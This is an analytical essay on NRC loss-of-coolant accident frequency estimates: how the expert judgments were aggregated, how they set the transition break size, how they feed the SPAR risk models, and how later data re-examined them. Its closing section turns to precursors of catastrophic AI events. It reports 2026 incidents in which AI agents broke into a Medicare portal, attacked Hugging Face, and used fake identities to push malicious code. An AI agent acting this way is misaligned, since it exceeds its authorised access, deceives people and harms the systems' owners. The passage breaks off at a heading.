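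The staff presented mixture results at the December meeting, but the committee judged that work unfinished. By March 2005 the revised draft included them. The committee's second letter, *Revised Draft NUREG Report* (2005), supported publication for comment but noted that the staff's preferred geometric-mean distribution was less conservative than the mixture. The committee accepted that specialists had not agreed on a best method. It suggested avoiding the dispute by choosing a break size larger than any the sensitivity studies gave at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year; a smaller break size would need its own justification.

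Two outside statisticians also reviewed the work, Corwin Atwood of Statwood Consulting and Alan Brothers of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), who doubted the corrections for overconfidence. NRC credits both with proposing additional sensitivity studies. Atwood also contributed ideas that the staff used to develop the analysis, so he was partly reviewing a method he had helped improve.

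When the NRC released the draft in 2005, it asked the public whether the geometric mean was appropriate and whether it should consider other rules. The staff later told an ACRS subcommittee that no comment had seriously challenged the study's approach or results, but Shukla records that they called the choice of aggregation method the "most passionate controversy remaining." The staff were summarizing criticism of their own work, so this is limited evidence of how strongly the commenters objected.

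The subcommittee met on November 27, 2007 under George Apostolakis, a co-author of the earthquake guidance that the ACRS had cited in favor of averaging distributions. By then Battelle, an NRC contractor, had repeated the calculations and found a few errors. Correcting them changed the means and medians by no more than 7 percent and the other percentiles by no more than 15 percent. A second check by NRC staff matched Battelle's results. The subcommittee supported publication and thought the study gave a good basis for choosing a transition break size.

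The full committee agreed in a letter of December 20, 2007. It also recommended that regulators base decisions on all the sensitivity results instead of relying on one aggregation method, and that the NRC adopt consistent guidelines for eliciting and combining expert judgments (Shukla 2008, *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on Draft Final NUREG-1829*). The staff accepted both recommendations in January 2008, though the agency did not publish its full guidance until 2024. The first recommendation was a change from 2004, when the committee had asked for one distribution that users could apply.

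### No single set for every use

The final report of April 2008 only partly met the committee's original request. It presents the geometric-mean estimates, corrected for overconfidence, as a reasonable representation of what the panel knew. It also gives complete arithmetic-mean and mixture results and a longer defense of the geometric mean, separates steam generator tube ruptures from other small PWR breaks, and compares the estimates with operating experience. The staff had also clarified what a fleet-average frequency means and how a poor safety culture could affect a single plant.

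NRC still did not recommend one set of frequencies for all uses, because the results depended so much on the aggregation rule. Users who wanted higher estimates could take the arithmetic-mean or mixture results, or the upper confidence bounds on the geometric-mean estimates. NRC conceded that making this choice was an extra burden on users, but argued that they could best judge what their application required.

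That is a reasonable answer when the uses differ. The geometric mean suits someone who wants to know what a typical panelist believed. An analyst calculating expected harm needs a mean that allows for the chance that A or C was right, which the geometric-mean figures largely leave out. The report could have given that advice without choosing one table for everybody. Without that advice, an analyst could use the "mean" column of the summary estimates as the probability of a break, although for BWR Category 4, giving the eight panelists equal credence produces a figure 36 times higher.

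## How regulators and risk analysts used the estimates

The study let its users choose an averaging rule, and the NRC was one of those users. The agency's rule writers needed a transition break size, above which a plant could analyze its emergency cooling under less strict assumptions. Its risk analysts needed LOCA frequencies for their models of individual plants. The two groups took different figures from the study, and the choice of averaging rule mattered much more for the risk models than for the rule on emergency cooling.

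### From a frequency to a pipe

The rule writers chose the break size by starting from a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. In 2004 the Commission had suggested comparing this with the mean frequency of breaks, but the staff used the more cautious 95th percentile, according to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026. This gave inside diameters of 6 to 10 inches for PWRs and 13 to 20 inches for BWRs.

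The next table compares these ranges with the sizes that other interpretations of the study would give. The first three rows are linearly interpolated between the published estimates on logarithmic scales.

| Frequency set equal to 1 in 100,000 per year | PWR break size | BWR break size |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, geometric-mean aggregation | about 3½ inches | about 6 inches |
| Mean, arithmetic-mean aggregation | just under 7 inches | 15 to 16 inches |
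| 95th percentile, geometric-mean aggregation | just under 6 inches | about 13 inches |
| 95th percentile, NRC's range | 6 to 10 inches | 13 to 20 inches |

The geometric-mean 95th percentiles match the lower ends of NRC's ranges, so the upper ends probably reflect other aggregation rules.

The staff then looked for a natural dividing line in the piping. In a PWR, the surge line and several other pipes that join the main coolant loop are 12 to 14 inches across, with inside diameters of 10.1 to 11.2 inches. The main loop pipes are about 30 inches across and have much thicker walls, and the panel thought they were much less likely to break. NRC therefore set the PWR transition size at the flow area of the largest coolant-boundary pipe outside the main loop. For BWRs it chose the larger of the feedwater and residual heat removal pipes inside the containment, which are typically 18 to 24 inches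 across. The exact size would vary by plant.

At these sizes, the mean break frequency is below the criterion of 10 per million reactor-years under either averaging rule. For PWR breaks larger than 10.1 inches, interpolation gives a mean frequency of about 0.5 per million with geometric averaging and 4.6 with arithmetic averaging. For BWR breaks larger than 18 inches, the corresponding figures are 1.5 and 5.5. The margin is smaller for a BWR whose largest relevant pipe is 18 inches, because the pipe's inside diameter is less than 18 inches and the pipe is below the 20-inch top of NRC's range. Even so, the choice of sizes largely follows the ACRS's 2005 advice to pick a size that would remain acceptable under any of the averaging rules. It also supported what the staff called regulatory stability in NRC's *Increased Enrichment of Conventional and Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs for Light-Water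 Reactors* (2025), since modest changes in the estimates would not require a new break size.

NRC also chose to treat the transition break as having one open end rather than two, arguing that the panel's frequencies refer to the area of a single round hole. The study defined its categories that way, although some panelists had counted both ends of a severed pipe. NRC further argued that doubling the area would greatly overstate the water lost from a broken surge line, because water leaves both ends at first but the flow from the hot leg side soon dominates.

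The staff considered a smaller transition size for the cold legs, the pipes that return cooler water to the PWR vessel. Stress corrosion should progress more slowly there, and the attached pipes are generally smaller. The staff dropped the idea because the panel's results were not detailed enough to distinguish hot legs from cold legs.

### Earthquakes and other excluded causes

The panel had left out several causes of LOCAs, so NRC checked whether any of them required a larger transition size. Stuck valves and blown seals cause leaks more often than broken pipes do, but the openings are smaller than the transition size. A dropped heavy load could also cause a LOCA, but cranes lift most heavy loads during refueling, when the reactor is shut down and its pressure is low. NRC judged that neither cause affected the choice of transition size.

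NRC studied earthquakes separately in *Seismic Considerations for the Transition Break Size* (2008), usually cited as NUREG-1903. The study found no record of an earthquake with peak ground acceleration between 0.2 and 0.5 g causing a catastrophic failure of a large pipe in a power plant. It also calculated that a crack would have to extend about 30 percent of the way through a pipe's wall and 145 degrees around the pipe for the pipe to break in a much rarer earthquake, of a size expected once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years.

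The NRC considered such cracks unlikely enough to ignore. A rough calculation supports this. If one plant in a hundred had a crack that large in a vulnerable weld, an earthquake expected once in 100,000 years would break a pipe about once in ten million reactor-years. The result depends on the assumed share of cracked plants, so inspections have to keep the actual share low.

An earthquake can also break a pipe indirectly, by collapsing the supports of a pump or steam generator. NRC analyzed two plants and found a mean frequency for such breaks of about 1 per million reactor-years. This is a tenth of the criterion, but including it would roughly triple the geometric-mean estimate for all other PWR breaks above the transition size, to about 1.5 per million reactor-years. The total would still satisfy the criterion, but two plants are a small sample for a risk that depends on local geology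 and on how each plant supports its equipment.

NRC had another reason not to raise the transition size. An earthquake strong enough to bring down these supports would probably also disable several emergency cooling systems or break several pipes at once, so designing the cooling system for a somewhat larger break would do little good. This is a sensible argument about where to spend money on safety, but it does not show that such accidents are rare. NRC did not increase the size specifically for earthquakes, and the margin came from rounding up to the next natural boundary in the piping.

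Newer data have made a generic answer less reliable. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, US plants reassessed their earthquake hazards, and the estimates for some sites changed noticeably. Under the 2026 proposal, each plant would have to assess indirect failures with current hazard data and confirm that the conclusion about cracked pipes holds at its site.

### Abandoned in 2012, revived for new fuel

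The NRC first proposed the transition break size in 2005, as part of a new section of its regulations, 10 CFR 50.46a. In 2007 the Commission told the staff to require each plant to justify applying the study's generic results. In June 2010 the staff issued draft guidance on how to do this, and the same year it sent the Commission a draft final rule.

The ACRS wanted the guidance to cover indirect earthquake damage as well. NEI, the industry's trade association, thought the guidance was already too complex. It proposed a simple checklist and worried about the added earthquake analysis. A group of PWR owners argued that existing inspections gave adequate protection against a large LOCA. In 2012 the Commission approved the staff's request to drop the rule, and the NRC withdrew the draft guidance in 2016.

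The idea came up again in a different project. Most reactor fuel contains no more than 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and fuel makers want to use more so that fuel can stay in the reactor longer. After long use, the pellets can crack into fine fragments. If the cladding swells and bursts during a LOCA, the fragments can escape into the coolant, and nobody has fully established whether they would stay cool enough. The Commission approved work on a rule for this fuel after a staff request in 2021, but told the staff to address the escape of fragments.

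The staff considered five ways of doing so and, after hearing from the industry, chose to revive 50.46a. Breaks above the transition size would become "beyond-design-basis" accidents. Plant operators would still have to show that they could cool the core after any break, up to the complete severance of the largest pipe. But for the larger breaks, they could assume realistic conditions, assume that outside power stays available, and count on equipment that does not meet the strictest safety standards. They would not have to assume that a piece of safety equipment fails at the same time. With these assumptions, some operators might be able to show that no fuel escapes in a large break.

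In 2005 the frequency estimates supported moving effort away from an unlikely accident. Now they would also let a plant use a less demanding test for fuel whose behavior in that accident is still uncertain. If the estimates are far too low, the plant loses some of the margin that could have covered that uncertainty.

Under the rule, an operator might also raise the reactor's power or give the emergency diesel generators more time to start. NRC expects some changes to improve safety, because operators could adjust their systems to deal better with small breaks, which are more likely than large ones. Other changes, such as a power increase, could raise the overall risk, and the proposal would allow them only if the added risk was acceptably small.

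The enriched-fuel project is now part of a much larger revision of reactor licensing, which President Trump ordered in May 2025. In February 2026, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed April 20 as the publication date for the proposal and November 23 for the final rule. The agency released the proposal on July 1, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), so the final rule may be late too. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that NRC called a separate rule, on reusing government test data, the first major change to its reactor regulations under the president's order. The transition break size was still a proposal when NRC finalized that rule.

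In draft guidance from late 2025, NRC also proposed an approach that does not depend on the panel's frequencies. The staff could treat a break at a particular location as beyond the design basis if the plant's design and operating programs make failure there highly unlikely and the applicant shows, with a realistic analysis, that the consequences would be acceptable. *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) notes that an applicant who met these conditions would not need an exemption from the existing rule. The approach mainly suits new designs, which the LOCA panel did not consider.

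### What each plant would have to prove

The panel estimated fleet averages, so a plant with unusual materials or loads could have a higher LOCA frequency. The 2026 proposal would let operators use the transition size for reactors that had a traditional operating license by the end of 2015, if they show that it applies to those reactors. Operators of newer designs, such as the AP1000, would have to propose and justify their own transition size.

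The NRC's draft guidance of January 2025 offers several ways to pass. A plant could rely on its approved license renewal as evidence that it manages aging, and on existing studies showing that its main pipes would leak detectably before they broke. For earthquakes, it could show that a crack extending around 80 percent of the pipe's circumference would have to be deeper than a quarter of the wall's thickness before the pipe failed. It could also use a fracture model to show that the probability of failure stays below 1 in a million at 80 years, which is too small to check against actual breaks.

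The panel assumed that plants would continue to inspect their welds about once every ten years. The industry has since been using risk arguments to inspect less often, and under some programs a plant could leave the largest pipes out of its sample. A low estimated break frequency could then help justify dropping the inspections that kept the frequency low. NRC acknowledges that it does not know how longer intervals would affect the panel's estimates. Its proposal would therefore require plants to inspect a sample of the welds in pipes larger than the transition size. The draft guidance sets the sample at 10 percent of certain weld types and directs plants to the welds most likely to fail.

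For this rule, NRC also commissioned a check of the old frequencies. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) published the check as *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*.

### Three large-break frequencies from one study

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) multiplies the frequency of each initiating event by the probability that the safety systems then fail. NRC maintains its own PRA models for US plants, called the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. These divide LOCAs into small, medium and large, so an analyst has to convert the panel's six cumulative categories into three separate bands.

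Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, compared two ways of deriving frequencies for the SPAR models from the study's results. Atwood had been one of the study's outside reviewers. Both methods use the geometric-mean results at 25 years, excluding steam generator tube ruptures, which the SPAR models treat separately. The methods differ only in where they set the boundaries between size classes. One uses the average boundaries from a sample of plants' own risk studies, about 2 and 6 inches for PWRs. The other uses the panel's boundaries of 1⅝ and 3 inches.

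For a large PWR break under the 6-inch definition, the analyst has to interpolate between the panel's figures for 3 and 7 inches. Eide and colleagues assumed a power law, in which the frequency *y* depends on the diameter *x* as

*y* = *a* × *x*^*b*

The mean falls from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 3 inches to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ at 7 inches, so *b* = ln(0.1) / ln(7/3), or about −2.7. This gives 2.43 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at 6 inches. The SPAR models use frequencies per year of reactor operation, and the analysts assumed that a reactor runs 90 percent of the time, so they divided by 0.9 to get 2.70 × 10⁻⁶.

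The table shows the resulting mean frequencies for PWRs, per million years of running time. The first column gives the values the SPAR models used in 2008. Its medium- and large-break figures came from the draft of the panel's study.

| PWR break class | Values in use in 2008 | Boundaries at 2 and 6 inches | Boundaries at 1⅝ and 3 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 577 | 854 | 761 |
| Medium | 510 | 135 | 326 |
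| Large | 1.33 | 2.70 | 17.8 |

The highest large-break figure is 13 times the lowest, although all three come from the same elicitation. Moving the boundary from 6 inches to 3 accounts for a factor of 6.6. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean at 6 inches would have a similar effect, raising the figure to about 15. Both changes together would raise it to about 81, or 30 times the 6-inch geometric-mean figure.

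In a PRA, a large PWR break is one that depressurizes the reactor quickly enough for the low-pressure pumps to inject water, so the boundary between medium and large breaks depends on the plant. In the plants' own PWR studies, it ranged from 4.3 to 13 inches. The geometric-mean frequency of breaks above 4.3 inches is about 24 times that of breaks above 13 inches. Where a good calculation of the plant's response exists, analysts should use it to set the boundary.

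An error in the boundary may also affect the calculated risk less than these ratios suggest. Calling a 4-inch break large instead of medium changes only which set of safety systems responds in the model, not how often the break occurs. The effect on the risk therefore depends on how reliable those systems are.

The analysts also used recent experience to adjust the small- and medium-break figures. The panel had raised its PWR estimates because of PWSCC, and with the 2-inch boundary those estimates implied a mean of 1,960 small breaks per million reactor-years. Eide and colleagues treated this as a prior equivalent to 0.382 breaks in 195 reactor-years. American PWRs then ran for another 252 reactor-years from 2004 to 2007 without a small break, which cut the mean by more than half, to 0.382 / (195 + 252), or about 854 per million. The same evidence would have lowered the large-break figure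 by only about 0.2 percent, because that prior was equivalent to 109,000 reactor-years.

Even counting small breaks required judgment. In 1991 a PWR leaked for about 16 hours at an average of about 80 gallons per minute (gpm), briefly peaking near 130. The panel's study counted the leak as a Category 1 LOCA because it had passed 100 gpm, but the database behind the SPAR models did not. Counting it would triple the frequency calculated directly from the 1988–2007 record, from 424 to 1,270 per million.

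### Leaving the choice to users

The NRC argued that users were best placed to decide which results suited their application. The two uses partly support this, because no single column in the study would have suited both. A rule writer who sets one cutoff for many plants can be cautious, and rounding up to the next pipe size does relatively little harm. A risk analyst who exaggerates the frequency of one accident may draw attention away from others that contribute more to the total risk.

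The SPAR example also shows the weakness of the policy. Eide and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the models are meant to use "central tendency" estimates, and because the arithmetic mean mostly reflects the highest individual estimates. The geometric mean represents a typical expert's estimate well, but a PRA calculates an expected rate of core damage, and the higher arithmetic means are better suited to that. The analysts explained their choice openly, and nothing suggests that they wanted a low number.

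A plant operator has more reason to prefer the lower set. The choice could matter for the problem examined in the South Texas study for which Popova and Morton fitted their curves. A large break can tear insulation off nearby pipes, and the debris can clog the sump that supplies the emergency pumps. If every break above 6 inches at some PWR blocked the sump and led to core damage, the added risk of core damage would be about 2.4 per million reactor-years with the geometric mean and 14 with the arithmetic mean. NRC's general guidelines for plant changes normally rule out an increase above 10 per million reactor-years, so the averaging rule alone could determine whether the plant passes.

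NRC reviews applications of this kind and can refuse a figure it finds too convenient, but a reviewer has a weaker case against a number from one of the agency's own tables. The same difficulty could arise under the 2026 proposal, which would let an operator justify a nonstandard transition size. The same criterion gives anything from 3½ to 10 inches for a PWR, depending on the statistic and the averaging rule.

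NRC's decision to let users choose an averaging rule would have been sounder if it had also required applicants to show their results under both rules, in line with the ACRS's 2007 recommendation. Reviewers would not need to settle the dispute over averaging when both rules lead to the same decision, as they do for the proposed PWR transition size. If the decisions differed, as in the sump example, reviewers would know that the outcome depends on one or two panelists with unusually high estimates, and could examine those panelists' reasons before approving the change.

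## Checks against later operating experience

Showing results under both averaging rules would reveal how much a decision depends on the rule, but not which results are closer to the truth. Only plant records can settle that, and only for the smallest breaks. NRC compared the panel's mean frequencies for Category 1 with the record through 2006, per reactor-year:

| Category 1 breaks | Observed | Panel's mean | Panel ÷ observed |
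|---|---|---|---|
| BWR, all | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 |
| PWR, all | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 |
| PWR, steam generator tubes | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 |
| PWR, everything else | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 |

The panel's two PWR parts add up to less than its total because they are geometric means, which do not add.

The close match for tubes mostly reflects how little the panel's mean, 3.7 per 1,000 reactor-years, differed from the base case of 3.5 that the panel started from. For BWRs, there are too few data to support such a close match. American BWRs had run for only about 1,000 reactor-years, so a frequency of 5.5 per 10,000 reactor-years corresponds to less than one event.

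For the other PWR components, the panel's mean was nearly five times the observed frequency. NRC attributed the difference mainly to the panelists' concern about PWSCC. The panel's 90 percent range, from 0.7 to 71 per 10,000 reactor-years, easily includes the observed frequency of 4.

This check provides little information about large breaks. Panelists A and J would both do reasonably well on it, although their medians for Category 6 differed by a factor of about ten million.

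### Two decades without a tube rupture

Records from after the elicitation are a fairer test because the panelists could not have seen them. Sallaberry and colleagues list the steam generator tube ruptures reported worldwide up to 2024. The most recent in the United States was at Indian Point in 2000, and the most recent anywhere was at Ulchin, South Korea, in 2002.

American PWRs ran for about 1,120 reactor-years between 2005 and mid-2024 without a steam generator tube rupture. The panel's mean estimate for 25 years of operation, 3.7 ruptures per 1,000 reactor-years, implies about four ruptures over that period and a less than 2 percent chance of none. But the panelists also forecast a decline to 2.1 per 1,000 by 40 years of operation, because plants were replacing their steam generators. That rate implies 2.4 ruptures and a 10 percent chance of none. Allowing for the panel's stated uncertainty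 about the frequency raises that chance to about 24 percent.

The panel therefore correctly predicted an improvement, and its forecast is compatible with what happened, though the improvement may have been faster than it expected. This is a modest success, and it concerns a frequency that the panelists could forecast by starting from a count, which they did not have for large pipes.

### Simulating four welds again

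The 2025 re-examination has two parts. In the first, Sallaberry and colleagues reran four of the 2004 piping analyses with xLPR, a fracture code that NRC developed with the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). They chose welds subject to stress corrosion cracking and left out the fatigue cases, which earlier work had found less important.

The code simulated 5,000 welds in each case. Most welds in the two PWR cases never crack, so for those cases it simulated only welds that do and weighted the results by the probability of a crack. About 1.75 percent of hot leg welds cracked within 80 years, so the 5,000 cracked welds represent about 286,000 welds (5,000/0.0175). The BWR cases needed no such adjustment because every simulated weld started with a crack.

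The next table shows Category 1 breaks that occurred despite leak detection. The BWR counts are worked back from the published frequencies.

| Weld | Equivalent number of welds | Breaks by 60 years | Frequency per weld-year at 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWR hot leg, 30 inches | 286,000 | 0 | below 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PWR surge line, 10 inches | 2.4 million | a few | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| BWR recirculation, 28 inches | 5,000 | 2 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
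| BWR recirculation, 12 inches | 5,000 | 5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The simulation produced no hot leg breaks, so the analysts used the zero-event limit of 3/*n*. With *n* = 286,000, this gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000. They divided it by the years of operation to get limits of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year at 25 years and 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ per year at 60. The limit is the same for every break size, and at 25 years the limit for this one weld is twice the panel's mean for all Category 5 breaks in an entire PWR. The simulation therefore cannot be used to judge whether the panel's large-break estimates are too high or too low.

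The hot leg run used a residual stress pattern based on the V.C. Summer weld that leaked in 2000. Residual stress is the stress that welding leaves in the metal, and this pattern favors long, shallow cracks, which are more likely to break a pipe before it leaks. A second run with a more typical pattern also produced no breaks. Fewer welds cracked, so the same 5,000 simulations represented about 1.5 million welds, and the limit at 60 years fell to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸.

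Sallaberry and colleagues compared this second limit with their estimate from operating experience, 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and considered the two equivalent. But the limit depends on how many welds the analysts simulated. Ten times as many simulations without a break would have put it well below the estimate. Their comparison for Category 2 breaks in the surge line has the same problem. The code produced no medium breaks there until about 75 years, so the 60-year figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ is evidently another zero-event limit. The Category 1 comparison for the surge line is more informative because the code did produce small breaks. The two methods differed by a factor of two in that comparison.

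The BWR results depend heavily on leak detection. All 5,000 simulated 12-inch welds had a Category 1 break within ten years when the simulation included neither leak detection nor inspections, but only five did when it assumed that operators would find any leak above 5 gpm. At least some of those five broke in the first month, because the code had combined a deep initial crack with high loads and weak steel. The analysts thought such failures were probably "non-physical," so these breaks are poor evidence for any frequency.

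For the 28-inch and 12-inch pipes, the simulated Category 1 frequencies were about 55 and 380 times the estimates from operating experience. The analysts had expected a large gap because they had reused the high loads from Harris's 2004 calculation and because the simulated welds lacked the remedies that real plants had applied.

The code also cannot separate the largest categories, because no simulated crack leaked as much as 25,000 gpm before the pipe broke. The analysts therefore used complete rupture to represent Categories 4, 5 and 6. *Example xLPR LOCA Frequency Estimates Compared to NUREG-1829 Expert Elicitation Results* (Homiack, 2022) proposed adding up the results for individual welds and comparing the totals with the panel's estimates for whole piping systems, but the 2025 analysis compared the results only weld by weld.

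### New counts of cracks and leaks

The second part of the re-examination uses plant records from 2005 to mid-2024 for pipes wider than 6 inches. Sallaberry and colleagues updated the rate of precursors, which they define as cracks or leaks that required repair or replacement, and multiplied it by the conditional break probability. They concluded that breaks in Categories 4 to 6 were at least ten times less frequent than the panel had estimated. They attributed the lower frequency to better materials and water chemistry, more inspections, and treatments that reduce stress in welds.

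The American counts support this explanation much better for BWRs than for PWRs:

| Reactor type | Precursors, 1970–2004 | Precursors, 2005–2024 | Change in rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 648 | 28 | about 16 times lower |
| PWR (Westinghouse designs) | 2 | 8 | about 5 times higher |

BWR remedies clearly worked, but much of the improvement came before 2004, and Galyean's and Lydell's base cases already reflected it. A comparison with the whole period since 1970 therefore overstates how much new information the later record contains.

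Chance alone is unlikely to explain the PWR increase. If the rate had been constant, the probability of eight or more of the ten precursors falling in the later period would have been only about 2 percent. Plants were inspecting more closely after the V.C. Summer leak, so they may have found cracks they would once have missed. Even so, these counts do not by themselves show a tenfold improvement.

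For PWR control rod nozzles, the analysts made the stronger assumption that the remedies had been fully effective, and they updated the old estimates as if no nozzle had failed after 2004. This cut the Category 1 and 2 frequencies by a factor of about 300. But their records include later failures at nine reactors, although the number of failures had generally declined since 2010. The result is better read as a forecast for plants where the remedies have worked than as an estimate from the fleet's record.

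### One update worked through

The report's example is the weld that joins a PWR hot leg to the reactor vessel. Each coolant loop has one, so a three-loop plant adds three weld-years for each year it operates. Through 2004, Westinghouse-type plants worldwide had accumulated 7,163 weld-years, and one such weld had leaked, at V.C. Summer. The mean leak rate was therefore 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per weld-year.

The analysts describe their starting distribution as a constrained noninformative prior. It keeps this mean but gives it little weight, equivalent to half a leak in half as many weld-years, or 0.5 leaks in 3,582. American plants then accumulated 3,371 weld-years without a leak. The update adds the new evidence to the old:

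new mean = (0.5 + 0) / (3,582 + 3,371) = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵

Two decades without a leak therefore roughly halve the estimated rate. But Sallaberry and colleagues report an updated mean of 1.28 × 10⁻⁵, which is one-eleventh of the starting value and less than a fifth of the value calculated here.

The most likely explanation is that they used a different prior. For the BWR welds, they used a lognormal distribution with a 95th percentile 100 times the median. A lognormal of that width with the hot leg's starting mean gives an updated mean of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is much closer to the published figure. The updated 5th percentile and median are also close to the published values.

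The shape of the prior matters so much because the mean of this lognormal is about 50 times its median. Most of the mean comes from very high leak rates. The new data, 3,371 weld-years without a leak, make those rates implausible, so the mean falls sharply while the median falls by only about a quarter.

This affects the main conclusion. The report's mean frequency for Category 5 breaks in the hot legs of a three-loop plant fell from 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ per year in 2004 to 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the update, a reduction of 89 percent. The simple update above would give about 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, a reduction of only 40 percent.

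The analysts tested three versions of the hot leg calculation, and the leak rate changed by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the three included the partial cracks found after 2004. The analysts list four flaws at these nozzles through 2004, including the V.C. Summer leak, and six at American plants afterward. When all of these are counted, the flaw rate more than triples, from 5.6 per 10,000 weld-years in the first period to 18 in the second.

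Breaks did not necessarily become three times as likely, because none of the later American cracks extended more than a quarter of the way through the wall, and a shallow crack is much less likely than a leak to lead to a break. The list also has no new flaws after 2011, which is some evidence that the remedies worked. But even the direction of the trend depends on what the analyst counts as a precursor.

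### The panel's answers inside the new estimates

The conditional break probability is harder to update, because no large break had supplied any data on it since 2004. Sallaberry and colleagues therefore worked it out from the 2004 elicitation, which they call a "reverse-engineering" approach. They took the geometric mean of the panelists' estimates for a piping system and divided its median by the median of the 2004 precursor rate:

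break probability = panel's 2004 break frequency / 2004 precursor rate

They then multiplied this probability by the new precursor rate. Substituting the first equation into the second step gives, for the medians:

new break frequency = panel's 2004 break frequency × (new precursor rate / 2004 precursor rate)

The new data affect the updated frequencies only through the ratio in parentheses, which is the same for every break size. If the panel's Category 5 frequency was a thousand times too low in 2004, the updated one is too low by the same factor, apart from any change in the precursor rate. An operating record without large breaks would not reveal the error.

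For the hot leg, the mean frequency falls by a factor of 58 from Category 1 to Category 5 in the 2004 figures and by a factor of 56 in the updated figures, so the rate of decline is still the panel's judgment.

Part of the apparent improvement also existed before the analysts added new data. Their 2004 mean for Category 5 breaks in the hot legs is about a fifteenth of the panel's mean for all PWR pipes, although the panel considered the hot leg one of the leading sources of such breaks. Combining the experts' estimates separately for each system is probably one reason, because with geometric means this usually lowers the total even when the estimates are unchanged.

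Dividing each published Category 1 frequency by its precursor rate gives a break probability of about 0.0014 for the hot leg, the surge line and both recirculation pipes. But the report lists 0.0077 for the surge line and 0.0069 for the recirculation pipes, so the analysts apparently applied the hot leg's probability to all four. Using the listed values would raise the Category 1 results for the surge line and recirculation pipes about fivefold, and the Category 5 results for the recirculation pipes nearly threefold. The BWR estimates would still be far below the panel's.

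The uncertainty ranges also look too narrow. Apart from a few apparent misprints, the 95th percentile of each break frequency is about 8.4 times the median for every break size, even though the panelists had been much less sure about large breaks than small ones. The hot leg's precursor rate alone has an error factor of 34, and multiplying it by a second, independent uncertain quantity should widen the range.

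### What the record can say about break probabilities

Plant records allow a direct check on the break probability for the smallest category. Sallaberry and colleagues tabulate cracks, leaks and losses of at least 100 gpm in reactor coolant piping worldwide from 1970 to 2024. Each share below is the number of breaks divided by the number of all recorded failures.

| Pipe diameter | Cracks and leaks | Breaks of 100 gpm or more | Share that were breaks |
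|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 inch | 664 | 17 | 2.5% |
| 1 to 6 inches | 557 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Over 6 inches | 1,422 | 0 | below 0.2% (95% limit) |

The pattern supports the panelists' view that small pipes are more likely to break, though it probably understates the number of cracks in small pipes because plants inspect them less.

For pipes over 6 inches, the limit of 3/1,422 is about 0.0021. The hot leg's Category 1 probability of 0.0014 is consistent with this limit, but the value listed for recirculation pipes is more than three times the limit. At that value, the 578 precursors in the American recirculation record should have produced about four Category 1 breaks. There were none, and the chance of that is about 2 percent. This is some reason to lower the recirculation value, which was derived from the panel.

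The record is too small to check the estimates for larger breaks. The implied probability that a crack or leak leads to a Category 5 break is about 2.5 in 100,000, so the expected number of breaks from 1,422 cracks and leaks is only 0.04. Lowering the 95 percent upper limit to that probability would take about 120,000 cracks and leaks without a break. The record is also consistent with a much higher probability.

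### Independence and newer evidence

Lydell, a co-author of the re-examination, was one of the original twelve panelists. His experience with the failure data made him an obvious choice as co-author, but the team also derived the break probabilities from precursor rates in his 2004 analysis. To test his influence, the team left his results out of the panel's geometric mean for the hot leg and reported that the mean break probabilities changed by less than 15 percent. This suggests that his panel results had little effect on the numerator of the break probabilities, but the test still used his precursor rate in the denominator.

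EPRI, the industry's research institute, used xLPR to estimate PWR LOCA frequencies in a February 2024 report, which it submitted to NRC for approval. According to NRC, EPRI wanted to compare its frequencies with the panel's and to study the time between a detectable leak and a LOCA. EPRI answered NRC's questions in August and October 2025. Both this work and the 2025 simulations use xLPR, which EPRI helped develop, so agreement between them would be weak confirmation.

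Experience abroad has been less reassuring. Since late 2021, the French operator EDF has found stress corrosion cracks in stainless steel pipes at several PWRs, mainly in the safety injection lines that carry emergency cooling water. The American record behind the 2025 estimates contains no cracks or leaks in safety injection pipes wider than 8 inches, and the updates use only American data from after 2004. They therefore do not account for the French cracks, even though similar pipes in American plants are mostly 6 to 12 inches across, largely within the size range where many panelists had expected aging to matter most.

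## Counting precursors of catastrophic AI events

The reactor estimates needed size classes with fixed thresholds, a unit of exposure, a record of cracks and leaks, and a probability that a crack or leak becomes a break. Estimating the frequency of catastrophic AI events, such as an AI system escaping human control and killing many people, would require equivalents of all four. No such catastrophe has happened, but in 2026 developers and testers documented dozens of lesser events in which AI agents broke into computer systems or deceived people without being told to. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

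Three of these events have detailed enough records to test the method. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it.

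### Severity without a common unit

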